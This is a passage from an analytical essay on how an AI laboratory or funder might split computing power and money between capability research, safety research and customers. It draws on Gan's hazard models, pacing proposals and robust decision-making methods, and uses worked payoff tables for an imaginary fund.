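The laboratory could instead leave capability research alone and take chips from customers. In the model, the value of services rises with the square root of the customers' share, so an 11.5% loss of that value means cutting the share from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research's share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Almost three times as much computing makes safety knowledge grow only 36% faster, because part of that growth rises with the square root of computing and the rest needs no computing. The extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 37% at month 15 and 43% at month 18, around when most of the danger occurs. The cumulative hazard H falls from 1.386 to 0.86, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

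### Who should give up the chips

Gan starts from the new split and compares taking one more percentage point of computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. The table measures services on Gan's index, on which the whole takeoff period is worth 31.3.

| Where the extra point comes from | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
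| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it frees at the end | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can never use more than 45% of the chips | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the point from capability research removes 25% more hazard. It delays the end by about 0.11 months, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. Slower progress also prolongs exposure to state risk, but in this scenario the extra knowledge reduces hazard by more than the longer exposure adds.

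How much customers lose from a delay depends on what happens after the takeoff period. Gan assumes that capability research then stops, which frees its chips. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share of computing power rises from 35.2% to 95% and the value of their services rises by 64%, so they lose a lot from even a short delay. If their share can rise only to 45%, the value rises by 13% and they lose much less.

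The two sources of computing power for extra safety research are equally good when the value rises by about 34%, which happens when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5%. Above this threshold, the extra computing power should come from serving customers, and below it, from capability research.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale, as reported by Gan, supports both cases. The company describes its computing power as one pool that it can move between uses and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but warns that it might end up with leased equipment that doesn't suit its needs. A laboratory might also continue capability research after overtaking human experts, to build something even stronger. Few chips would then reach customers, and the case would look more like the table's last row.

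### What changes the answer

Some assumptions settle the question whatever customers can use later.

| Assumption | Baseline | Capability research should pay, even if customers can use every freed chip | Customers should pay, even if they cannot use any freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of computing | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Exponent linking computing to the pace of research | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
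| Exponent linking computing to the value of services | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |
| Part of safety learning that needs no computing | Half | At nine tenths | No case reported |
| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | 1 | No case reported | Below 0.14 |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% | Above 30.2% | No case reported |

When capability research has most of the chips, losing one percentage point of the laboratory's total removes a smaller fraction of what it has and delays it less. Allowing a larger loss of services also favours taking chips from capability research, because customers will already have given up a lot and each further chip they lose is worth more to them.

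The value of services is the hardest of these to estimate. Gan cites estimates that demand for language models falls roughly in proportion as price rises, which would put the exponent near zero and favour taking the chips from capability research. But those estimates cover the short run, and customers may respond more strongly over several years.

The answer does not depend on how dangerous AI is. Gan varied the 75% probability from 5% to 90%, and the threshold stayed at 63.5%. Changing the takeoff period to 9 or 36 months moved the threshold only to about 61%. Two people who strongly disagree about the danger could therefore still agree on where the chips should come from, provided they both think safety research works.

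### What the laboratories' accounts imply

At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of computing spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The share spent on everything else was therefore at least 62% in 2025, just below the 64% line in the table, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, above it. Gan concludes from the 2026 accounts that extra safety computing should come from capability research.

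However, "elsewhere" includes free users, the company's own use of Claude and safety research. If those took more than nine of the 73 points, capability research would be below 64%. The Tom's Hardware estimate given earlier suggests this is possible. In that estimate, at least 66% of the spending goes to training, research and internal use. Subtracting the 6% of research computing that went to safety leaves about 62%, and subtracting internal use would lower the share further. But 66% is a minimum, so the true share could still be above 64%.

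OpenAI's research shares for 2024 and 2025, given earlier, also fall on both sides of the line. If the share is between 42% and 64%, whether customers should pay depends on how many freed chips they could use.

Gan also argues from Anthropic's behavior. The company says it is "first and foremost a research lab" and has had more demand than it could serve. It therefore seems to value using a chip for research above the money the chip would earn from customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which is worth less to society than to the company. A regulator who also counted the danger would cut research before rationing customers further. This argument doesn't depend on whether the research share is 62% or 73%, so it may be the better one.

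### Why safety research should come early

The 58% result is for a safety share that stays the same for all 18 months. The laboratory could instead use more chips for safety research at the start and return them to customers later. Safety knowledge reduces the danger in every month after it is gained, so early research helps most and research in the last month does almost nothing. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because by the end the laboratory has eight times as much computing power and much better models.

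Gan's best schedule changes the shares at 12 levels of capability. It puts more than a third of the chips into safety at first and returns safety's share to 5% when capability is halfway to the endpoint, at about month 15. This lowers the risk to 51%, with the same total loss to customers and no delay in capability. A simpler schedule does nearly as well, with a risk of 52%. It gives safety 25.8% of the chips for roughly the first 12 months and 5% after that.

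At this budget, the timing of safety spending matters more than the source of the chips. Moving the spending earlier lowers the risk by almost seven points. Letting the 12-stage schedule also cut capability research lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. With three times the budget, cutting capability research lowers the risk by another two to eight points, depending on how many chips customers can use afterwards. The best schedules make most of that cut at the start.

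In the growth models described earlier, safety's share often rises as society gets richer, but here it falls. One reason is that the danger ends after 18 months, so there is less left to protect against as time passes. Another is that learning depends on the share of chips given to safety, not the number. Giving safety 10% of the chips in the last month uses eight times as many chips as in the first month but produces no more learning.

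The case for spending early also depends on safety research not becoming much easier as models improve. For safety's share to rise relative to customers' share, the productivity of safety research would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month, and more than threefold over the whole period if it grows with capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If such gains continue, they would be a reason to keep some of the money for later.

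### A year of safety research first

The companion paper also studies a much more extreme plan. The laboratory puts every chip into safety research for 12 months, then resumes its original path and reaches each capability level exactly a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, 12.5% of the chips do the work that 50% would have done a year earlier. The other 87.5% can stay in safety research until the end.

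This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan puts their loss at 13% of the value of five years of services, a small share because most of that value comes late. Five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two, so the loss is about 1.8 times everything customers would have received in those two years. The model also lets the laboratory's computing power keep doubling while it has no sales, whereas a real company would have to find someone else to pay for the chips.

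A milder version lasts 7.5 months. The laboratory then gives 21% of its chips to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The risk is 8%, and customers lose about half of the first two years' value, or 4.1% over five years.

Gan designed these plans for a regulator who wants to promise limits on both the monthly hazard and delay. The hazard limit in the scenario is 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model alone would be 57 times that, so safety knowledge must halve it nearly six times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The laboratory needs about 17 months and has 30, so the regulator cannot keep the promise if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. If the lead over a rival allowed only four months of delay instead of 12, safety research would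 have to be at least 78% as productive as assumed.

The case for learning first depends on whether knowledge from today's models still applies to much stronger ones. The next table shows a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research chips to safety research and keeps 45% of its computing power for customers. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge from the start that still works at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best month |
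|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In these cases, starting too early takes away at most three points, but losing half of the knowledge takes away about 15. Research into which safety methods still work after a jump in capability would therefore help a laboratory more than finding the perfect month to pause.

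### Weak points

Both papers are preprints from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the drafts, and Gan checked the output and takes responsibility for it. The two calculations above can be done on a calculator, but the best schedules come from a numerical search. Gan reports that separate methods gave the same risk for each schedule, and cautions that a better schedule may exist. These checks can catch errors in the mathematics but do not test the assumptions.

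The most important assumption is how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan's figure uses the AI Futures Project's guess that strict rules would lower the risk to 40%. Under that guess, front-loaded safety spending would leave a risk of 51%. The remaining risk would be 58% if the same 12-month pause lowered the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%. The choice of source matters less, since the threshold stays between 62% and 65% in both cases.

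The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because a system still under control helps to make its successors safe. If the final model's state risk continued at full strength and fell only as knowledge grew, the risk would be above 99% even with the larger safety share, but the threshold would rise only to 65.8%. The model is therefore more useful for deciding where chips should come from than for predicting how safe anyone would be.

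The model includes only one laboratory and assumes that its discoveries don't spread. The 12-month limit on delay represents the rival, which never reacts. A competitor could copy a capability result and use it without the safety knowledge that protects the first laboratory, so the competitor's AI system would be more dangerous than the equation implies. Safety methods could also spread, which would make them more valuable. Neither effect is small, because open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier.

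Customers' use of AI doesn't add to the danger either, because state risk depends on how capable the model is, not on how many chips serve it. Taking chips from customers therefore reduces risk only if those chips go to safety research, and giving customers more chips does no harm. Someone worried mainly about criminals using AI would reject that assumption and see a stronger case for taking chips from customers than the table shows.

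### Proposals to move computing power

The question became political in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the policy group behind the recommendations by Fist and colleagues. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which focuses on reducing existential risk, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a set level of capability.

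Gan reports four options from the proposal:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that AI research may use only models from some months earlier, for example nine
- a limit on each company's existential risk, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors judging it

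IFP wants the government to identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses one, incentives would push its chips and staff towards either wider use of existing AI or making further automation safer. This safety work could improve society's defences as well as the models. According to Gan, Amodei argues for using the time gained from slower development to do safety research.

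Gan's results support Amodei on this point, if safety research works. By the companion paper's formula, a one-month pause at the start removes 0.255 of total hazard if the chips used for capability research go to safety, but only about 0.06 if every chip goes to customers. IFP's two destinations therefore differ greatly in how much they reduce this risk. Wider use may still be worthwhile for its own sake, but only to the extent that customers can use the extra chips. If they cannot use them all, the 70% minimum would leave some idle.

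The support for the minimum shares is weaker. They leave 5% for capability research, while the best constant splits that Gan finds under the baseline assumptions all leave about 20% or more. By the same calculation as for halving the research share, a 5% share would delay the end by 15 months, but the lead allows only a year. Gan raises the research share to 7.7% to fit that limit. Even at that share, the risk would rise by 5.4 points if safety research taught the laboratory nothing, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models.

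A threshold triggered only by visible danger may also come too late. In the scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A pause stops being worthwhile after about month 15 if customers get all the chips, and after about month 17 if safety research gets the chips capability research was using. By then the current model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left to reduce. IFP's thresholds would have to trigger well before the harm they guard against, which means persuading companies to give up chips based on a forecast.

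A monthly limit on risk also allows more total risk than it seems to. A limit of 4.9% a month for the three companies together would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan's plans have a much lower chance only because they stay far below the limit for most of that time.

Any of these rules would need someone to check how companies use their chips. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of computing for safety or say who should give it up. Anthropic says it plans its computing as a whole, not by task, and its 6% estimate for safety relied on rough labels.

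The imaginary fund could try to pay a laboratory to change how it splits its computing power, though it can't impose a split. At Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, one percentage point of the company's computing power cost about $15 million a month, so $100 million would pay for one extra point for safety research for just under seven months. The fund would want those months early, and its contract would have to require that the point come from capability research, because the company could otherwise take it from customers. The fund would also need a record of how the company used its chips before the contract began, to rule out the displacement described earlier.

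## Choosing a split when the probabilities are unknown

Most of the calculations so far have relied on a guessed probability or price, such as the 20% chance that a capability project is harmful. One board member might say 2% and another 50%, and neither could prove the other wrong, but they still have to divide the $100 million.

### Deep uncertainty

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, calls this situation deep uncertainty. It arises when analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

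Funders of AI research disagree about the model, the probabilities and the values. On the model, they argue over how much of the gain from safety work is lost to faster racing. On the probabilities, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of experts and forecasters whose estimates of extreme risks from AI varied by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. On values, Jones's best safety budget nearly doubled when he counted one future generation as well as people now alive.

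More evidence does not always narrow the range. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of researchers gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

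### Robust decision-making as a procedure

Lempert, Popper and Bankes do not try to settle the probabilities first. Their method, robust decision-making, looks for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the values of everyone involved. For the fund it would work like this:

1. List the possible splits of the money.
2. Build a model that turns a split and a set of assumptions into a result, and run it for hundreds or even millions of sets of assumptions. Each set is one future.
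3. Score every split in every future, using each board member's own measure of success.
4. Take the split that looks best and search for futures where it does badly. Find out what those futures have in common.
5. Change the split or add a new one to deal with those futures, then search again.

People suggest strategies and judge whether a future is believable. Computers search the possible futures, because a person can follow only a few variables at once and tends to overlook cases where a favourite plan fails.

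*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of the method, describes an early use of it on climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They tested the three policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then focused on the five assumptions that mattered most. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if buyers' preferences differed and either the new technology got cheaper as it spread or people learned about it by using it. This gave policymakers a short list of conditions to debate and investigate, which is more useful to a divided board than a single forecast.

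Each round of results can also add options to consider. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood walls, where the first round might suggest a layout that nobody had considered.

Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first, because people can examine and remove them later, whereas an omitted future can wreck the strategy if it happens. This is good advice as long as someone does examine the futures on which the choice ends up depending. The next example shows how much can depend on one of them.

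### Four rules applied to the fund

Suppose the board has narrowed the possibilities to two futures: a harmful one, in which capability results spread fast and do a lot of damage, and a benign one, in which they spread slowly and mostly do good. For each future, the table gives every split's net benefit, in millions of dollars, and its regret, which is how far that benefit falls short of the best split's. All the figures are invented.

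| Capability/safety split | Harmful future | Benign future | Regret if harmful | Regret if benign | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | −60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 45 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 20/80 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

**Expected value.** The board weights each split's results by their probabilities and picks the split with the highest average. If p is the chance of the harmful future, 80/20 is worth 60 − 120p, 50/50 is worth 45 − 45p, and 20/80 is worth 10 + 10p. So 80/20 is best if p is below 20%, 50/50 if p is between 20% and about 64%, and 20/80 if p is higher.

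Under **maximin**, the board picks the split whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −60, 0 and 10, so it picks 20/80. The board needs no probabilities to do this, but it ignores every result except the worst, so it would still pick 20/80 if 50/50 brought $1 billion in the benign future.

Under **minimax regret**, the board picks the split whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. That split is 50/50, which is never more than $20 million short.

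**Robust satisficing.** The board decides what result would be good enough, then picks the split that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this as the standard of rational choice when the odds are too uncertain for maximising to make sense. If "good enough" means not losing money, the 50/50 and 20/80 splits pass in both futures. If it means a gain of at least $15 million, no split passes in both.

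The board can also apply a standard of this kind to a range of probabilities, as Lempert and colleagues suggest. Suppose its members agree only that p is between 10% and 70%. The 50/50 split has an expected value of at least $15 million over 94% of that range, compared with 46% for 80/20 and 33% for 20/80.

In the two-future example, the board can defend a 50/50 split using three of the four rules. The members don't need to agree on p if they all put it between 20% and 64%. If one member puts it at 2%, the board's disagreement is about the value of p.

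### A third future changes the answer

One member adds a future in which capability research is dangerous and only heavy safety spending works. The 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80 splits bring −40, −30 and 25, so their regrets in this future are 65, 55 and 0. Their largest regrets over all three futures become 80, 55 and 50, so 20/80 is now the minimax-regret choice.

Nobody has said how likely the third future is. Under minimax regret, it would affect the choice as much at a probability of one in a million as at one in two. Under expected value, if the harmful and benign futures are 40% and 60% likely when the third is ruled out, the board should move from 50/50 to 20/80 only if the third has a probability above about 19%. If its real probability were 2%, choosing 20/80 because of it would cost almost $12 million in expected value.

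The change is also narrow. If 50/50 lost $24 million in the third future instead of $30 million, its largest regret would be 49 and it would rank first again. The result therefore depends heavily on the list of futures and their payoffs, which deserve at least as much of the board's time as the choice of rule.

Adding an option that the board would never choose can also change its decision. For example, with the first two futures, the board could also consider an all-safety split that brings $55 million in the harmful future and loses $30 million in the benign one. The largest regret of this split is $90 million, so the board would reject it. But it raises the best result in the harmful future, which increases the largest regret of 50/50 to $55 million. The board therefore switches to 20/80, whose largest regret is $50 million.

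Lempert and colleagues point out related faults in minimax regret that Leonard Savage, the statistician behind the rule, described himself. It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. It is undemocratic, because a view counts the same whether one member holds it or nine do, and members can get the result they want by misstating how seriously they take a future. Savage recommended it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities but sure that some of the available strategies will keep even the largest loss acceptably small. That condition holds for a mistake that costs the fund $20 million but not for futures in which people lose control of AI, so a board that puts such a future in the table should not expect the rule to handle it well.

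Robust decision-making addresses some of this at the revision step. The board has learned that 50/50 fails when only heavy safety spending works and that 20/80 gives up gains in a benign future, so it can look for a split in between. If results changed in proportion to the money, a 35/65 split would bring 10, 27.5 and −2.5 in the three futures, and its largest regret would be 32.5, well below 50. But if safety spending has to pass some threshold above 65%, this split would fail in the third future as badly as 50/50 does. The board should find out whether such a threshold exists before debating decision rules further.

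The board can also look for projects that do well in every future. Fist and colleagues call a policy low-regret only if, among other things, it costs little or brings clear benefits even when the danger turns out to be unlikely. One area they want governments to support is technology for verifying how other countries use their AI chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. If $10 million doubled that number for a year, the board would have little to regret in any of the three futures, though the work might produce nothing usable.

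### Rules fixed before anyone knows how safety research works

Gan uses minimax regret on the laboratory described earlier. Here the regulator must fix the shares of computing power for capability research, safety research and customers for the whole takeoff period, before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as the baseline assumes, or half of early knowledge stops working on stronger models, or the danger continues after the takeoff period. In three of them, each chip used for safety research also speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a chip used for capability research would.

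Gan tried 11,804 splits in all 13 cases and kept only those that stayed within the earlier limits on lost services and delay in every case. If customers can use all the chips that capability research frees at the end, the best fixed split gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

| How safety research works | Risk of catastrophe at the laboratory's usual split | Risk under the fixed split | Extra cut from knowing in advance |
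|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% | None |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | None |
| Danger continues afterwards at full strength | Almost 100% | 99% | None |
| Also advances capability | 75% | 59% | 5.4 points |
| Also advances capability, and learning rises with the number of chips | 59% | 36% | 5.9 points |

Without spillover, the regulator can work out in advance how much customers will lose under each split, because their losses don't depend on how well safety research works. The ranking of the splits within the limit on those losses hardly changes either, so a wrong guess about how well safety research works does almost no harm. With spillover, every chip moved into safety also speeds up the frontier a little, so customers lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this could have spent more on safety within the same limit, and that missed chance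 accounts for the 5.9 points. The direct effect of spillover on the danger is small, about 0.6 points in the simplest case.

A free and perfect test for spillover would reduce the regulator's worst regret from 5.9 points to zero. A test of whether safety research was weak would leave it at 5.9. When Gan varied other features of the model, the regret from spillover ranged from 7.2 to 10.7 points, and no other regret exceeded 1.13.

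A split with low regret can still be risky, as the third row of the table shows, because regret measures the distance from the best available choice, and all the choices may be terrible. A gap in percentage points shrinks as the probabilities approach 100%, so Gan warns that a different measure could rank the splits differently in the most dangerous cases. The result also holds only for splits that never change and for Gan's 13 possibilities. Regret is small partly because those possibilities leave out doubt about the shape of the danger and the value of customer services, which might have made regret large.

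Gan's regulator has promised customers a certain level of service, so when it learns of spillover, the faster progress leaves room for more safety spending. The imaginary fund has made no such promise, and it would count the added capability against the project unless its members think that capability does more good than harm.

### A fee and a hard limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how to control a developer who learns things the regulator cannot see. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer learns more about which it is as research proceeds. Research cannot be undone, and the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, for example because it does not bear all the damage. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. It looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result,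 which is maximin applied to every possible way the developer could learn.

Under the best policy, the developer pays a fixed fee to start and can then do as much research as it likes, with no further tax, up to a hard limit. The regulator sets the fee so that a developer who expected to learn nothing would be barely willing to take part. Any chance of learning makes taking part more attractive, so the regulator can be sure of collecting the fee.

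Below the limit, a tax on each extra step would only distort the developer's response to news. If the developer, who is more eager to continue, becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer keeps getting just enough good news to continue, although the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs.

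In one of their examples, research up to level l brings a benefit of l if the technology is good. If it is harmful, it does damage of e^l to the developer and twice that to society. A developer who is 90% sure that the technology is good, and expects to learn nothing more, will continue until the possible damage to society is 18, while the regulator would stop at 9. If a few years without a disaster make the developer 99% sure, these figures rise to 198 and 99. As long as no disaster occurs, the developer can keep growing more confident while the possible damage grows without limit. Under a simple tax on each unit of research, the regulator's worst-case loss is therefore unlimited.

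The same kind of policy is still best if the regulator is also unsure how costly learning is or what the developer wants. If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the limit based only on its own beliefs, not on the developer's reports.

A fund could write such a limit into a grant by capping the computing power a team may use or how capable its model may become, and then leave the team alone below the cap. This fits the staged grants described earlier, except that the fund should not raise the cap just because the team has grown more confident. But a fund can bind only its own grantees, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has authority over the only developer.

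### Thousands of economic futures

The largest application to AI is about jobs and growth. In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated economies. The model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. Sytsma varied the speed of automation, the productivity gains and how much tasks depend on one another, and scored the packages on income growth, inequality, regret and robustness.

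Every best-performing package included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how fast automation spreads by itself. Many packages could produce moderate growth, but there were few routes to transformative growth, and these required particular technical conditions.

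This kind of result is useful to a divided board, which can agree now on the part that appears in every good package and spend its research money on finding out the two facts that decide the rest. But Sytsma measures growth and inequality, so the study gives no reason to think that capability research is safe. In the study, robustness means the share of simulated futures in which a package reaches its goal, and philosophers have doubts about counting futures in that way.

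### Is "good enough in most futures" a rational rule?

Mogensen and Thorstad take robust satisficing seriously but raise two difficulties. One is that it may rely on probabilities implicitly. A board that counts the futures in which a split succeeds is in effect treating them all as equally likely. In the three-future example, the 20/80 split gains at least $15 million in two futures out of three, and each of the other splits does so in one. Suppose the benign future is then described in more detail, as three versions with the same payoffs but different reasons for slow diffusion. The 20/80 split now succeeds in two futures out of five and the others in three, although only the description has changed.

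Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may be answerable. The developers of robust decision-making also have a more modest defence. They use the search mainly to show where a strategy fails, so a board does not have to count anything to find out which assumptions make a 50/50 split fail.

The other difficulty is why anyone should settle for "good enough", since robustness doesn't require it. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed a robust way of maximising, which is to consider every possible set of probabilities, count them all equally, and choose the option that is best over the largest share of them. In the two-future example, 50/50 is best over 44% of the range, 20/80 over 36% and 80/20 over 20%, so his method chooses 50/50.

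To defend satisficing, Mogensen and Thorstad compare it with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Here the voters are the two possible futures. If each can vote only for its favourite split, the harmful future votes for 20/80, the benign one votes for 80/20, and the 50/50 compromise gets no votes. If each votes for every split that avoids a loss, 50/50 and 20/80 get two votes each and 80/20 gets one. Under approval voting, a widely acceptable option can win even if it is nobody's favourite. But in this case it leaves the board with a tie, and changing the threshold for an acceptable result can change the winner.

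They argue against Lempert and colleagues' use of regret to define "good enough." The all-safety split above gives one reason to agree, since an unwanted option can make an acceptable split fail a regret test.

Defenders of expected value reply that none of this is necessary. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix the probabilities but still says to keep to expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". A board that picks 20/80 because of a third future is acting as if that future were fairly likely, and it should have to say so. If its members are very unsure, they can calculate what more research would be worth, as in the earlier example of a year's delay.

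Critics of relying on a best guess reply that it can be badly wrong in ways the evidence doesn't rule out. If the board's best guess is a 15% chance of the harmful future, 80/20 beats 50/50 by less than $4 million. If the true probability is 40%, 80/20 loses by $15 million. Considering the whole range of plausible probabilities avoids that mistake but causes other problems. If the probability could be anywhere from 10% to 70% and the board may choose any split that is best somewhere in that range, this rule eliminates none of the three splits. If the board instead judges each split only by its worst case, the most extreme estimates determine the choice.

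Experience can't settle the dispute yet. Lempert and his colleagues have said that their method's usefulness needs empirical testing, but Mogensen and Thorstad note that the consequences of long-term decisions take too long to observe. Existing studies cover how people use the tools and what they think of them.

The expected-value side has the stronger argument about single futures, because a rule that treats a one-in-a-million chance the same as a one-in-two chance would let the board member who imagines the most extreme future decide the split. The other side is right that the board should not trust one number for p. The board can use probabilities without relying on a single estimate. It can calculate the probabilities at which its decision changes, ask each member whether their own estimate is above or below those values, and prefer a split that stays acceptable across the range that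 members defend.

### Plans that change

In Lempert and colleagues' own test, on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, no fixed strategy was robust, and they built their case on one that could change along the way. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe it as a safety valve, which ensures that emissions are cut without the cuts becoming too expensive. Such a plan needs signposts, which are measurable indicators, and triggers, which are the signpost levels at which the plan changes.

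Suppose the fund spends half its money in the first six months and decides how to split the rest once a signpost correctly shows which of the three futures it is in. If results are proportional to spending, the starting splits lead to these totals.

| Split for the first six months | Harmful | Benign | Only heavy safety spending works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | −20 | 60 | −7.5 | 40 |
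| 50/50 | 10 | 52.5 | −2.5 | 27.5 |
| 20/80 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 25 |

Every plan that can change beats the best of the three original fixed splits, whose largest regret was 50. The fixed 35/65 split has a largest regret of 32.5, which is better than the plan that starts at 80/20 but worse than the plans that start at 20/80 and 50/50. Of those two, starting at 20/80 is slightly better. If the board drops the third future, 50/50 is the better start, with a largest regret of 10.

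A signpost doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the harmful and benign futures are 40% and 60% likely, and the signpost reads "benign" in 90% of benign futures. The board should move the remaining money to 80/20 only if the reading lowers the chance of the harmful future below 20%. For that, the signpost must wrongly read "benign" in no more than about a third of harmful futures. The board can act on a weaker reading when moving money towards safety, since the fund can reverse that move in the next grant round.

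The fund could watch the following signposts. The trigger levels are suggestions.

| Signpost | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|
| How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones | Below three months in two readings in a row | Stop new grants for published capability methods and move the money to defences |
| Spillover from the fund's safety projects | A method clearly raises general ability when tested on an otherwise identical model | Count the project as capability research and review it before publication |
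| Unspent safety money | More than a quarter left after six months | Pay for training and access to models, then consider other uses |
| Long tasks that AI does alone | Software projects of several weeks | Review the whole split at once |

The last trigger comes from Sarma and colleagues, who also suggest reassessing plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn that annual reviews will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, and that the leading benchmarks often become useless within two years. So the fund would need several measures and would have to replace some over time.

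Each signpost has a weakness. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four while the UK institute's estimate for hacking was shrinking. With a single trigger at 3.5 months, the fund might have switched one way and back without any real change in the lag. It would be safer to stop capability grants when the lag falls below three months and resume them only when it rises above six. Unspent safety money may mean that the field has run out of good projects, or that a university takes seven months to hire someone. If the spillover test reclassifies a $10 million project from safety to capability, a 20/80 split becomes 30/70 without any change in spending, and the board has to decide whether to restore the balance.

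The bigger problem is that the fund may respond too slowly. Suppose it takes two months to measure the lag, up to three for the board to meet and four for new grants to start. The total could reach nine months, more than twice the average lag of open-weight models. By the time the fund's new defensive work begins, anyone may be able to download a model with the ability that set off the trigger. The fund therefore has to tie its triggers to what the best closed models can do and choose the replacement projects in advance.

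Sarma and colleagues would let innovation spending continue whatever people believe about timelines. That is sensible for access to a computing cluster, which the fund can switch off, but much less sensible for a published training method, which it cannot recall.

A trigger can redirect only the money that is left. If the board starts at 80/20 and learns after six months that it is in the harmful future, it can move its remaining $50 million to 20/80 and gain $10 million. But the methods already published have caused a net loss of $30 million and cannot be recalled, so the trigger for such methods has to come before publication.
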